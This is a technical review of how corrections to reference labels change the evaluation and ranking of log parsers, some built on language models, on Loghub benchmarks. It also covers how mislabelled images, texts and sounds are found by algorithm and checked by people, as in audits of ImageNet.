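Khan and colleagues also sorted the wrong templates by type, which helps show which parsers could gain from the corrections. A template is over-general if it matches everything the reference template matches and more. For example, `status is <*>` is over-general if the reference is `status is false`. All the correction rules except the double-space rule make reference templates more general, so under those rules a wrong template can become right only if it was over-general before the correction.

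LogCluster, MoLFI, LKE and LogSig produced almost no over-general templates, at most 0.1% of their output on average. They could gain almost no matches from the corrections but could still lose some, and the PTA of all four fell by 1 or 2 points. Drain's share of over-general templates was 19.4%, and its PTA rose from 0.27 to 0.29. SLCT's share was nearly as high, at 17.5%, so it could also gain matches. But its PTA fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so it must have lost more matches than it gained.

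Khan and colleagues predicted that corrections would matter more as parsers improved, and parsers have since improved a great deal. LogBatcher was the best of several parsers using language models that Beck and colleagues tested. With GPT-3.5, it reached a PA of 0.88, averaged here from the published scores for the 16 Loghub logs. A template that exactly matches a corrected reference can't also match the original if the two differ. Scoring LogBatcher against the original templates would therefore probably lower its PA far more than it would lower the PA of a parser that scores 0.20.

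Some of LogBatcher's advantage may come from the corrections, because it applies Khan and colleagues' rules to its own output. For example, it merges `<*><*>` into `<*>` before returning a template. Beck and colleagues inspected templates from the parsers they tested and found that a significant share would have counted as correct after similar steps. A parser can therefore score higher by adopting the benchmark's notation, without getting better at finding variables.

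### Metric choice and template correction as causes of rank change

The choice of measure changed the ranking far more than the corrections did. Khan and colleagues compared the rankings from GA, PA, PTA and RTA in pairs, using the original templates. Spearman's coefficient ranged from 0.455 for GA and PA to 0.846 for GA and RTA, and averaged 0.666. SLCT ranked first on PA but tenth on GA, while Spell ranked eighth on PA and second on GA.

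The paper doesn't report a correlation between the original and corrected rankings, but the published ranks can be used to calculate one. For PA, the squared rank differences in the table add up to 20, so the Spearman coefficient is 1 − (6 × 20)/(14 × 195) = 0.956. The same calculation gives 0.98 for GA, 0.94 for PTA and 0.97 for RTA. As a check, the formula also gives the published value of 0.455 for the correlation between the GA and PA rankings on the original templates.

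So correcting the templates barely changes the order of the 14 parsers, while switching from GA to PA changes much of it. The corrections also make GA and PA agree only slightly better. The coefficient between them, again calculated from the published ranks, rises from 0.455 to 0.55. Even after correction, Drain scores 0.86 on GA but 0.34 on PA.

After correction, however, the top-ranked parser no longer depended on the measure. On the original templates, Drain was first on GA, PTA and RTA, and SLCT was first on PA. On the corrected templates, Drain was first on all four.

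### How reliable the corrected templates are

The strongest check on the corrections is to compare them with source code, but Khan and colleagues could do this for only HDFS, Hadoop and OpenStack. In all three, the changed templates matched the source code. The Loghub samples don't record which version of a program produced them, so finding the right source code means searching many old versions for statements that fit the messages, and some of those versions may no longer be available.

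These three systems contain 171 of the 1,363 templates, and the rules made 54 of their 614 changes there. Some rules went almost unchecked, because only 2 of the 82 true/false changes, 1 of the 44 changes to user-defined strings and none of the 13 changes to consecutive variables fall in these systems. Khan and colleagues also read through all the corrected templates by hand, but reading templates without the source code relies on the same kind of judgement that produced the original errors.

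Checking the changed templates can't reveal errors that the rules missed, either. The rules would change `status=idle` only if "idle" were on the list, and the list for Loghub-2k didn't include it.

The rules and the three listed strings also come from the same templates that the rules correct. The 28.5% figure is therefore the share of templates that fit patterns Khan and colleagues had noticed, and the true share of wrong templates may be higher or lower. Khan and colleagues recommend experiments on other benchmarks. *A Story About Cohesion and Separation* reports that the larger Loghub-2.0 collection later adopted the rules, but that doesn't show the rules are correct.

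The mixed-token rule may even move some templates further from the source code. In an example from Dai and colleagues, it would shorten `Block not found: blk_<*>`, which follows the logging statement, to `Block not found: <*>`. This removes the fixed text "blk_", so a parser that recovers what the developer wrote is marked wrong. Khan and colleagues argue that the change loses no information, since the shorter template matches every message that the longer one does. The three mixed-token changes in Hadoop passed the source-code check, but the other 25 are in systems where no such check was possible.

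Drain's first place on PA may still be correct. The rules were not based on any parser's output, so they weren't designed to favour Drain. But if some of the unchecked changes are mistaken or arbitrary, part of Drain's 7-point lead over SLCT may come from matching Khan and colleagues' conventions. Ranking the parsers with each rule applied separately would help to settle this, especially the one for dot-separated variables, which accounts for about half of all the changes.

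### One parser, four scores

Khan and colleagues measured a PA of 0.29 for Drain on the original templates, but *Logram*, the paper that introduced PA, had reported 0.748 for Drain on the same logs. The Logram parser scored higher than Drain in that paper, at 0.825, but lower in Khan and colleagues' results, where Drain led by 0.29 to 0.19 before the templates were corrected and by 0.34 to 0.17 afterward.

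The likely cause is how the two studies decided whether a template was right. For the earlier scores, people inspected the parsing result of each message. Khan and colleagues used a program that requires an exact match. A person might accept `<*>.<*>` for the number 3.5, but a program comparing it with `<*>` will not. Khan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier figures, partly because the code published with Logram calculates only GA.

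Drain's scores on individual logs seem to fit this explanation. On Apache, where the rules made no changes, the hand-checked PA was 0.693 and Beck and colleagues' automatic scoring gave 0.69. On Thunderbird, where the rules made 68 changes, the hand-checked PA was 0.803 and the automatic scoring gave 0.05. The comparison is rough because Beck and colleagues used the corrected templates and may have run a different version of Drain.

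Their scores also differ from those of Khan and colleagues. On the same corrected templates, Drain's average PA over the 16 Loghub logs is 0.43 in their tests and 0.34 in Khan and colleagues'. The 9-point difference is larger than the 5 points Drain gained from the corrections. Different software versions or settings could explain it, and so could faults in the corrected files. Beck and colleagues found that extra spaces in the log message column caused scoring errors, and they replaced the column with the original.

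Such differences don't undermine Khan and colleagues' comparison of the two sets of templates, because both of their scores come from one setup, but they make it risky to compare PA scores from different papers. Of the 29 parsing methods that use language models in Beck and colleagues' review, 14 were tested on the original Loghub templates, 6 on the corrected ones and 8 on Loghub-2.0, with some tested on more than one.

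Khan and colleagues' corrected templates seem not to have changed since 2022. The last of three versions of their replication package, *Artifact for "Guidelines for Assessing the Accuracy of Log Message Template Identification Techniques"* (Khan, Shin and colleagues, 2022), dates from 7 February of that year. Khan's thesis of November 2023 repeats the rules, counts and rankings. It also repeats an error in the original text, which puts LenMa ahead of AEL on GA although the accompanying table has AEL ahead. *DeepParse* used the corrected set in 2026 and gave as one reason for staying with Loghub-2k that all the competing parsers had used it.

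## Competing corrections of the same logs

Khan and colleagues wrote their eight rules to make the reference templates of Loghub-2k more reliable. Other researchers have since added rules, dropped some, or changed how the rules work, so the same parser output can get very different scores depending on whose templates a study uses. Most of this disagreement concerns Loghub-2.0, the larger collection that many researchers now prefer.

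### The labelling of Loghub-2.0

Jiang, Li and colleagues took the 14 datasets of Loghub-2.0 from the same raw logs as Loghub-2k. The datasets range from 21,320 messages for Proxifier to 16.6 million for Thunderbird. The five annotators could not read all of that, so they divided the work into five steps:

1. **Preprocessing.** A program separated each message from its header, discarded messages without any letters, and set duplicates aside.
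2. **Grouping.** It sorted the messages into rough groups with the same severity level, the same component and the same one to three most frequent words. Words such as "root" and "true" did not count.
3. **Annotation.** Each annotator went through the groups in alphabetical order and wrote one template for each kind of message, following Khan and colleagues' rules.
4. **Matching.** If a message fitted several templates, the program chose the one with the most fixed text. Messages that fitted none went back to the annotators.
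5. **Refinement.** In settling their differences, the annotators preferred templates that keep the format of the message. For "1165 bytes (1.13 KB) sent", they chose `<*> bytes (<*> KB) sent` over `<*> bytes <*> sent`.

The larger logs gave the annotators better evidence than a sample of 2,000 messages could, because a value that is constant in the sample may well vary across several million messages. But the annotators had no source code, and Jiang and colleagues name annotation errors as the main threat to their results.

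### Scale, metric and label quality

Jiang and colleagues ran 15 parsers on the new collection. Khan and colleagues had tested 13 of them, and the other two, UniParser and LogPPT, learn from labelled examples. Nine of the 15 failed to finish at least one dataset within 12 hours.

Template-level scores fell sharply on the larger logs. Drain's average FGA dropped from 0.75 on Loghub-2k to about 0.55, and LogPPT's average FTA dropped from about 0.64 to 0.5. PA rose for several parsers, including Drain, but frequent messages dominate it even more in the larger logs. In the Spark log, the 10% of templates with more than 10,000 messages each account for most of the messages.

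The choice of metric changes a parser's score even when the log and its labels stay the same. For the parser AEL, average GA is about 0.1 higher than average FGA on Loghub-2k and about 0.3 higher on Loghub-2.0. Each gap arises entirely because GA counts messages and FGA counts templates.

The size of a dataset also affects parser scores. The Spark log has 36 templates in the small sample and 236 in the full version, and the largest number of variables in one template rises from 3 to 24. No parser in the detailed comparison had an average FGA above 0.16 on messages with five or more variables. LogPPT learns from 32 labelled examples by default, which is more than the number of templates in several Loghub-2k logs, so its examples covered nearly every template in those logs. Larger groups are also harder to get right, because one misplaced message makes the whole group wrong. LogPPT's GA was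 close to 0.95 on the rarest tenth of templates and below 0.5 on the most frequent tenth.

None of this measures label quality. Loghub-2.0 has more messages, and new annotators wrote new templates for it, so some of the fall in scores may come from the labels. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the added messages, the same output for the same messages has to be scored against different templates.

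### Language-model parsers on original and corrected templates

In *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models*, Beck and colleagues ran seven parsers built on language models three times each with GPT-3.5. They compared the parsers' scores on the original Loghub-2k templates with their scores on Khan and colleagues' corrected ones. LogBatcher, which needs no labelled examples, gained most from the correction, followed by LILAC, which gives the language model a few labelled messages (two or four in this test).

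Beck and colleagues suggest that language models "intuitively" prefer the corrected format. But all seven parsers used the same model, and there are other reasons why the two that gained most would match that format. Both clean up their output with steps like Khan and colleagues' rules, and LILAC's labelled examples came from whichever version it was scored against. The weaker parsers also had less to gain.

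LILAC's gain is what one would expect, because its developers had tested it on Loghub-2.0, which Jiang and colleagues' annotators labelled in the corrected style. Beck and colleagues find the gain interesting because they take Loghub-2.0's templates to correspond to the original ones.

In a small extra test, Beck and colleagues labelled 2,000 messages from a security audit log in the corrected style, using eight templates. LogBatcher had the highest PA of the tested parsers on Loghub, but its PA here was 0.00. Its templates were often close to the reference, with an average similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical). LILAC, which was given four examples, reached a PA of 0.78. Beck and colleagues think that even one example might be enough to show a parser the preferred style. But style cannot explain the whole difference, because LogBatcher also grouped the messages badly, with a GA of only 0.27,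 and LILAC's examples gave it half of the eight templates.

### Five versions of the Loghub-2.0 templates

In *A Story About Cohesion and Separation*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues make the most thorough comparison of competing corrections. They collected outputs from six parsers on all 14 Loghub-2.0 datasets and scored the same outputs against five versions of the reference templates.

The six parsers are Drain, Preprocessed-Drain (which cleans messages before passing them to Drain), LILAC without labelled examples, LibreLog, LogBatcher and LUNAR. The last four use language models. The five versions are the original Loghub-2.0 templates, the standard corrected templates from the Loghub-2.0 repository, and three that Qin and colleagues produced with the correction code published with LogBatcher, UNLEASH and LUNAR. Qin and colleagues did not test UNLEASH, which is also a parser, because it learns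 from labelled examples and the choice of examples would have affected its output.

The four sets of rules overlap, but no two are the same:

| Rule | Standard | LogBatcher | UNLEASH | LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double spaces | yes | yes | no | yes |
| True/false values | yes | yes | no | no |
| User-defined strings | yes | yes | no | no |
| Digits | yes | yes | no | yes |
| File paths | yes | yes | no | no |
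| Mixed tokens | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Variables joined by a separator | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Consecutive variables | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Values after "=" | no | yes | no | yes |
| Hexadecimal numbers | no | no | no | yes |

The standard set is Khan and colleagues' eight rules. LogBatcher's developers considered these incomplete and added rules for particular logs. One added rule turns both `tty=ssh` and `tty=NODEVssh` into `tty=<*>`.

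Rules with the same name can also work differently. The standard version merges two variables into one placeholder only if a dot separates them, while LUNAR's version does the same for other symbols, such as dashes and colons. This is partly why the number of rules is a poor guide to their effect. By the published percentages, the eight standard rules change only 12 of the 3,488 original templates, because the annotators had already applied them, while UNLEASH's two rules change 127.

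A rule can also introduce an error. Qin and colleagues illustrate the rule for user-defined strings with the change from `PCI Root Bridge` to `PCI <*> Bridge`. The rule is meant to match user names such as "root", but here "Root" is part of a hardware component's name.

### The best parser under each version

GA and FGA scores were the same under all five versions. Corrections can change the groups by merging two templates, as a few did in Loghub-2k, but Qin and colleagues saw no such effect on the scores in Loghub-2.0. The versions differ only in the text of the templates, which PA and FTA measure but GA and FGA do not.

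The best parser on PA changes with the version for 8 of the 14 logs, and the best on FTA changes for 7. The table counts the logs on which LUNAR and LogBatcher each have the highest score, based on the list of winners that Qin and colleagues published.

| Version | Templates changed | Messages affected | LUNAR best, PA | LogBatcher best, PA | LUNAR best, FTA | LogBatcher best, FTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
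| Original | – | – | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Standard | 12 | 0.015% | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| LogBatcher | 216 | 1.7% | 7 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| UNLEASH | 127 | 1.5% | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| LUNAR | 423 | 14.5% | 13 | 0 | 13 | 1 |

Under its own developers' rules, LUNAR is the best parser on PA for every log except Zookeeper, where Drain leads under all five versions.

The largest change is in LUNAR's PA on OpenStack, where the same output scores from about 0.44 to 0.96 depending on the version, a range of 0.517. LUNAR's FTA on this log varies by only 0.188. OpenStack has 48 templates for more than 200,000 messages, so a few frequent templates can account for half the log. Preprocessed-Drain, whose PA on this log varies by 0.467, replaces LUNAR in first place under the LogBatcher and UNLEASH rules.

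Some of the other reversals may be between parsers with nearly equal scores. Qin and colleagues list the winner under each version and the range of each parser's scores, but give full FTA scores only for the standard version. In that version, LUNAR leads LILAC on OpenStack by 0.854 to 0.833. On HDFS, LogBatcher beats LUNAR by a wide margin under the standard templates, 0.946 to 0.731, but LUNAR comes first under the rules of LogBatcher's developers.

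More accurate parsers are more sensitive to the choice of version, as Khan and colleagues predicted. LUNAR's PA varies by at least 0.04 on six logs, while Drain's varies by that much on three.

### Why LUNAR gains under its own rules

The results only partly support the suspicion that researchers choose rules that suit their own parser. LUNAR's jump from first place on 6 logs to 13 fits it, but LogBatcher does worse under its own developers' rules, dropping from first place on 3 logs to 2 on PA and from 5 to 2 on FTA. LUNAR also gains under those rules and under UNLEASH's.

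Researchers seem to have chosen rules paper by paper rather than formed rival camps. The same three researchers developed LogBatcher and UNLEASH, yet the two sets of rules give different templates in 95 cases. All four of LUNAR's developers had worked on Loghub-2.0, and their new rules differ from its standard version on 434 templates. Choosing rules this way could still introduce bias. Developers who study their parser's mistakes will notice wrong-looking reference templates when the parser's output differs, but they are less likely to notice a bad template that the parser reproduces.

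LUNAR's rules may be better in places. A hexadecimal number such as 0x1001fdfe is almost certainly a variable value, so a reference that treats it as fixed text is probably wrong. The rule for separators, which turns `Input split: <*>+<*>` into `Input split: <*>`, is harder to judge because the message looks the same whether the program printed two variables with a fixed plus sign between them or a single value that contains a plus sign. The longer template is right in the first case and the shorter one in the second.

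Shared formatting conventions probably explain more of the differences than bias or better rules. The groups are the same under every version, so the versions differ in where the placeholders go. On HDFS, LogBatcher and LUNAR have the same FGA, 0.968, but their FTA scores differ by 21 points, and which one scores higher depends on the version.

LUNAR's 13 first places under its own rules are weak evidence that it is better at finding variables. A better test could apply a single set of rules to both the parsers' output and the reference templates, so that differences in notation don't affect the scores. If LUNAR still led on 13 logs, the evidence would be strong.

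### Templates taken from source code

Checking the five versions against the logging statements in the source code could settle many of these disputes, at least for HDFS, Hadoop and OpenStack, the three systems whose code is available. The check would be informative because the best parser on each of these systems changes between versions, for both PA and FTA.

Such templates already exist for parts of these logs. Khan, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection*, extracted 26 for a reduced HDFS log, 175 for Hadoop and 21 for OpenStack. The 21 OpenStack templates cover about 80,000 messages, yet the annotators of Loghub-2k wrote 43 for a sample of only 2,000. The two sets of messages differ, so the comparison may not be fair, but the Loghub-2k annotators may have split some templates that belong together.

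Even with the source code, some choices remain. *LLM-SrcLog* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a parser that reads the code before the program runs. It gives the example of a statement, `log.error(Bar.getUserName("0"))`, that contains no message text. The text comes from another function, which returns one of two messages, for an unknown user or an invalid identifier. The parser follows the call and writes a template for each message, while someone who looked only at the logging statement would write a single `<*>`. Both answers are consistent with the code, but a parser's score would depend on which one the benchmark used.

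Some log text doesn't appear in the available source code, because a program may log an error message passed to it by another component or use a closed-source third-party library. LLM-SrcLog parses such messages with a version of Drain. Without this fallback, the number of templates it finds for Hadoop drops from 101 to 72. Its F1 score on Hadoop, which combines precision and recall over templates, was 0.71 with the largest language model that Sun and colleagues tried. DivLog, which uses only log messages and labelled examples, scored 0.75. On Zookeeper, LLM-SrcLog scored 0.93 and DivLog scored 0.91.

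*KELP* instead builds logs from known templates. It takes 165 to 180 templates from three Loghub logs and replaces their variable values with synthetic ones, so the correct division of each message is known by construction. But the templates still come from Loghub's annotators, and synthetic values may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

### PMSS, a score that needs no reference

Qin and colleagues propose evaluating parsers without reference templates. Their parser medoid silhouette score (PMSS) measures whether each message is closer to its own template than to other templates from the same parser. It adapts the silhouette score, a standard way to judge clusters without knowing the right grouping.

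Distance here is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the template's fixed text into the message. Let a be a message's distance to its own template and b its distance to the nearer of two neighbours. To save time, the program sorts the templates alphabetically and uses only the ones just before and just after. The message's score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If the template does not fit the message at all, s is 0. The program averages s over the messages of each template, then averages the results over all templates, so rare templates count as much as frequent ones.

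Suppose a log contains the messages "retry 1", "retry 2", "status is true" and "status is false". One parser returns the correct templates, `retry <*>` and `status is <*>`. Another copies each message as its own template. The program ignores plain numbers in templates because they are nearly always variable values, so it reduces both `retry 1` and `retry 2` to "retry".

| Message | Parser | a | b | s |
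|---|---|---|---|---|
| retry 1 | correct | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| retry 1 | copying | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| status is true | correct | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| status is true | copying | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The other two messages get the same scores as their partners, so PMSS is 0.58 for the correct parser and 0.50 for the copying one. PMSS ranks the parsers correctly here only because some of the variables are numbers. On the "status" messages, the copying parser gets a perfect score for treating a variable as fixed text, which is the mistake Khan and colleagues wanted to correct. In a log whose variables were all words, copying every message would give a PMSS of 1. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that variables other than numbers remain a difficulty.

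PMSS does better on real parsers than this example might suggest. Qin and colleagues compared it with FGA and FTA, using the standard corrected templates. Over 84 results from six parsers on 14 logs, Spearman's coefficient is 0.648 between PMSS and FGA and 0.587 between PMSS and FTA, compared with 0.670 between FGA and FTA.

These coefficients pool all the logs, so they partly reflect easy cases such as HealthApp, where Drain fails almost completely (FGA 0.010, PMSS 0.003). Choosing between good parsers is harder. The parser with the highest PMSS also has the highest FGA on 7 of the 14 logs, and the highest FTA on only 3. On average, its FTA is 9.8% below the best. Qin and colleagues did not calculate correlations within each log, because six parsers are too few.

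PMSS is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with FTA, because FTA depends heavily on which version of the labels is used. On HDFS, LogBatcher and LUNAR have very different FTA scores but similar PMSS scores (0.655 and 0.664), which suggests that the two parsers differ there mainly in notation.

But PMSS also favours some parsers. By the published scores, Preprocessed-Drain has the highest PMSS on five logs, as many as LUNAR has outright, although it is not the best on FTA under any of the five versions. Qin also helped develop Preprocessed-Drain. Nothing suggests that the team designed PMSS to favour it, but a metric can reflect its developers' idea of a good template, just as correction rules can.

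### Accuracy and anomaly detection

Another option is to judge parsers by how well their output works for a later task, such as anomaly detection. This requires labels for which logs are abnormal, but it doesn't require agreement on where a placeholder should go.

Khan and colleagues tested whether more accurate parsing leads to better detection. They combined 13 parsers with seven anomaly detectors, five of them based on deep learning, and measured parsing accuracy against templates from source code. They had to drop OpenStack because no detector found any of its anomalies. Only 4 of its 2,068 logs were abnormal. (A log here means the sequence of messages from one run or one block of data.)

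They found no strong correlation between parsing accuracy and the detectors' F1 scores, whether they measured accuracy by GA, PA or FTA. On Hadoop, Spearman's coefficient ranged from −0.569 to 0.053. On HDFS it ranged from −0.166 to 0.656, and 5 of the 21 coefficients were above 0.5, so parsing accuracy seems to help some detectors on that dataset. The Hadoop results are weaker evidence because that dataset has only 54 logs, a fifth of which were for testing.

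Khan and colleagues argue that detection depends instead on distinguishability, the separation of normal from abnormal logs that Khan's thesis also requires. To test this, they took parser outputs that had the property and merged the most frequent templates until at least one normal log matched an abnormal one. For the few outputs that lacked it, they removed the logs that caused the overlap, which on HDFS meant at most 9 of 15,026 normal logs. They conclude that distinguishability is essential to accurate detection, but the merging may exaggerate its importance because combining frequent templates also removes other information that a detector could use.

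*DeepParse*, by contrast, gives some evidence that higher PA improves anomaly detection. It replaced Drain with its own parser in front of the anomaly detector LogBERT, using logs from an industrial partner. On authentication logs, PA rose from 0.89 to 0.98 and the detector's F1 score from 0.912 to 0.947, while false alarms fell from 147 to 96 a day. Results on configuration logs improved similarly. But this compares only two parsers, and the new one may have improved the grouping as well as the templates, so the gain can't be attributed to PA alone.

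Anomaly detection is therefore a poor way to choose between the five versions. A detector that uses only the sequence of template groups would work equally well with any of them, because the corrections didn't change the groups' scores. The choice matters for tools that read the template text or the variable values. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes these as needed for diagnosis.

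### Versions in use in 2026

Most 2026 papers on new parsers report results on Loghub-2.0, including *SCOPE*, *VarParser*, *MicLog* and *Small is Beautiful*. *DeepParse* uses the corrected Loghub-2k. *Small is Beautiful* compares its parser with LogBatcher, LUNAR and LILAC, whose ranking on PA and FTA depends on the correction rules.

Some studies train a parser on one version of a dataset and test it on another. *A Word is Worth 4-bit* (2025) trains its parser on 50,000 lines from Loghub-2.0 and tests it on a revised Loghub-2k. Both collections come from the same raw logs, so the parser may already have seen many of the test templates. Where the two versions use different notation, the parser may also be marked wrong for using the notation it learned.

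Qin and colleagues used five versions of Loghub-2.0 in their test, so naming the collection is not enough to make scores comparable. They recommend that researchers state exactly which corrections they applied and report results under more than one version.

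## Finding mislabelled images, texts and sounds by algorithm

Khan and colleagues could read all 1,363 log templates by hand, but many benchmark datasets are far larger. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing because the official test labels are secret, has 50,000 photographs, and QuickDraw has more than 50 million drawings. For their 2021 study of ten image, text and sound datasets, Northcutt and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to flag labels that looked wrong and paid people to check only those. Later audits have often combined automatic flags with human checks in the same way.

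### How confident learning flags a label

The algorithm comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It compares the labels with a classifier's predictions in four steps:

1. **Predict.** A classifier gives each item a probability for every class. It must not have trained on that item, or it might repeat a wrong label it had memorised. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues used ResNet-50, an existing network trained on separate photographs. For most other datasets they trained classifiers themselves, each time holding back the items to be predicted.
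2. **Count.** Each class has a threshold, which is the average probability the classifier gives that class on items labelled with it. An item counts as truly belonging to a class if its probability reaches the threshold. If it reaches several, the most probable class counts.
3. **Estimate.** The algorithm scales these counts to the number of items with each label. The result is a joint distribution, a table of how often each given label occurs with each true class. Adding up the cells where the two differ gives the estimated share of wrong labels.
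4. **Rank.** An item's margin is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other class. If the estimate is 300 wrong labels, the algorithm flags the 300 items with the lowest margins.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs labelled "cheetah" and 100 labelled "tiger".

| Given label | Counted as cheetah | Counted as tiger | Below both thresholds | Estimated wrong labels |
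|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah | 72 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| tiger | 4 | 76 | 20 | 5 |

Of the 80 photographs labelled "cheetah" that reach a threshold, 8 (10%) look like tigers, so the algorithm estimates that 10 of all 100 photographs with that label are tigers. It estimates 15 wrong labels in total, so it flags the 15 photographs with the lowest margins. A photograph labelled "cheetah" with probabilities of 0.10 for cheetah and 0.85 for tiger has a margin of 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75 and would be high on the list.

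Separate thresholds help because a classifier's confidence varies between classes. But the method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the item's true class, and an unusual photograph can look like a label error. Northcutt and colleagues give the example of an airplane seen from inside its cockpit.

### What the crowd workers confirmed

Five crowd workers compared each flagged item with typical examples of its given class and of the class the algorithm proposed. They could choose either label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the given label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged items.

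| Dataset | Content | Items checked | Confirmed | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | drawings | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
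| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged items, and 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues call the 3.3% a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged items.

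However, the definition of "error" is broad. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, a majority of workers preferred the proposed label in 1,428 cases and rejected both labels in 293. Workers reached no majority in another 598. In the remaining 597, most workers saw both classes in the photograph, so the original label was correct but incomplete.

### The ranking that did not change

Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 existing networks on ImageNet with the 1,428 new labels, leaving out the other 1,488 doubtful photographs. The overall ranking hardly changed.

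Larger models did worse than smaller ones only when tested on the relabelled photographs by themselves, where ResNet-18 overtakes NASNet. News coverage sometimes left out this restriction. VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets*, for example, reported that larger models did worse once ImageNet and CIFAR-10 "were corrected for labeling errors".

Even there, NASNet gave the corrected label more often than the wrong one (66.3% against 19.6%). ResNet-18 gave the corrected label 82.4% of the time and the wrong one 6.5%. By the score-shift formula, correcting these labels changes the gap between the two networks by about 0.9 points on the whole set.

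### The noise-prevalence simulation

Many private datasets are probably noisier than ImageNet, so Northcutt and colleagues simulated a higher share of mislabelled items. They kept the 1,428 relabelled photographs and recalculated the scores as they removed more and more of the others at random.

Let N be the fraction of photographs in the remaining set that were relabelled. Suppose the smaller network leads by D points on the relabelled photographs, scored with the corrected labels, and the larger network leads by L points on the rest. The two tie when N × D = (1 − N) × L, or N = L/(L + D).

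ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when mislabelled photographs, scored on their corrected labels, make up about 9% of the test set. Northcutt and colleagues describe this as an increase of just 6 percentage points, but it triples the share from 2.9%. Reaching 9% would require discarding about 32,600 of the 47,084 other photographs. The two models also seem to have been nearly tied on those other photographs. The study's two versions of ResNet-50 trail ResNet-18 by 9 and 16 points on the relabelled photographs, so for ResNet-18 to overtake at 9%, ResNet-50's lead on the rest can only have been about 1 to 1.5 points.

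The CIFAR-10 simulation is much weaker evidence because the relabelled set has only 18 photographs. A small network, VGG-11, overtakes the larger VGG-19 after a 5-point increase, having got 12 of the 18 right to VGG-19's 7.

Both simulations assume that the extra errors in a noisier dataset would resemble the ones already found. This is doubtful, because a careless annotator also mislabels easy photographs, which most networks would classify correctly, and such errors would not favour small networks.

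### Did ResNet-50 choose photographs that suit its relatives?

The relabelled set probably favours networks that resemble the ResNet-50 used to flag the images. That ResNet-50 would score 0% on the set's original labels and 100% on the corrected ones. None of the 34 tested networks got these scores, so the two versions of ResNet-50 among them must differ from the one used for flagging, perhaps in how they crop the photographs.

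The individual scores give some support to this suspicion. The 34 networks came from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras, and the table shows some of their ranks on the relabelled photographs.

| Network | Library | Rank, original labels | Rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PyTorch | 34 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 20 | 2 |
| VGG-19 | PyTorch | 22 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | Keras | 29 | 26 |
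| ResNet-50 | Keras | 9 | 28 |
| NASNet | Keras | 1 | 29 |
| AlexNet | PyTorch | 31 | 34 |

One library's version of ResNet-50 ranks 2nd and the other's ranks 28th, although both are the same size. The top 12 networks on the corrected labels all come from PyTorch. If a PyTorch network also flagged the suspect labels, shared weights or image processing could explain much of this ranking.

Network size may still contribute to the reversal. Among the PyTorch ResNets, the two deepest rank lowest, at 9th and 16th. But AlexNet, an early and fairly weak network, ranks last, and two very small SqueezeNets are just above it. The reversal also disappears when each network gets five guesses per photograph.

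### Crowd workers and experts

The flags also missed many errors. Three of the researchers and an experienced data labeller reviewed one unflagged photograph from each ImageNet class and, where possible, one flagged photograph, without knowing which was which. The algorithm had flagged nothing in 66 classes. The reviewers spent an average of 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers, and looked up unfamiliar species and objects.

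| Verdict | Flagged, crowd | Flagged, experts | Unflagged, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed label is right | 24.7% | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both labels are right | 11.1% | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither label is right | 6.4% | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| All errors | 42.2% | 41.4% | 16.0% |

Crowd workers and experts found almost the same share of errors, but the crowd workers accepted the algorithm's proposed labels too readily. For one photograph labelled "tick", the algorithm proposed "scorpion" and the crowd workers agreed, but the animal was a camel spider, which is neither.

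The algorithm left 89% of ImageNet unflagged. If 16% of those photographs have errors, that adds 14 points to the original 6%, for a total of about 20%. In more than half of the added errors, both labels are right. The experts' verdicts imply that the original label is wrong for about 9% of the whole set, and the algorithm flagged only about a third of those photographs.

Northcutt and colleagues found that the ranking of the networks did not change, but they had corrected only a minority of the wrong labels. Correcting more of them could still have changed the order.

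### Relabelling all of ImageNet

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had already published a more complete correction in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They collected candidate labels from six varied models and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. Five people judged each candidate label for the other 24,889 photographs. The new labels, called ReaL, allow several correct answers per photograph.

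Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the less accurate half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Beyer and colleagues conclude that newer models had partly learned the quirks of ImageNet's labelling. For example, photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model choosing at random among the right answers would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the strongest models matched it 71% of the time.

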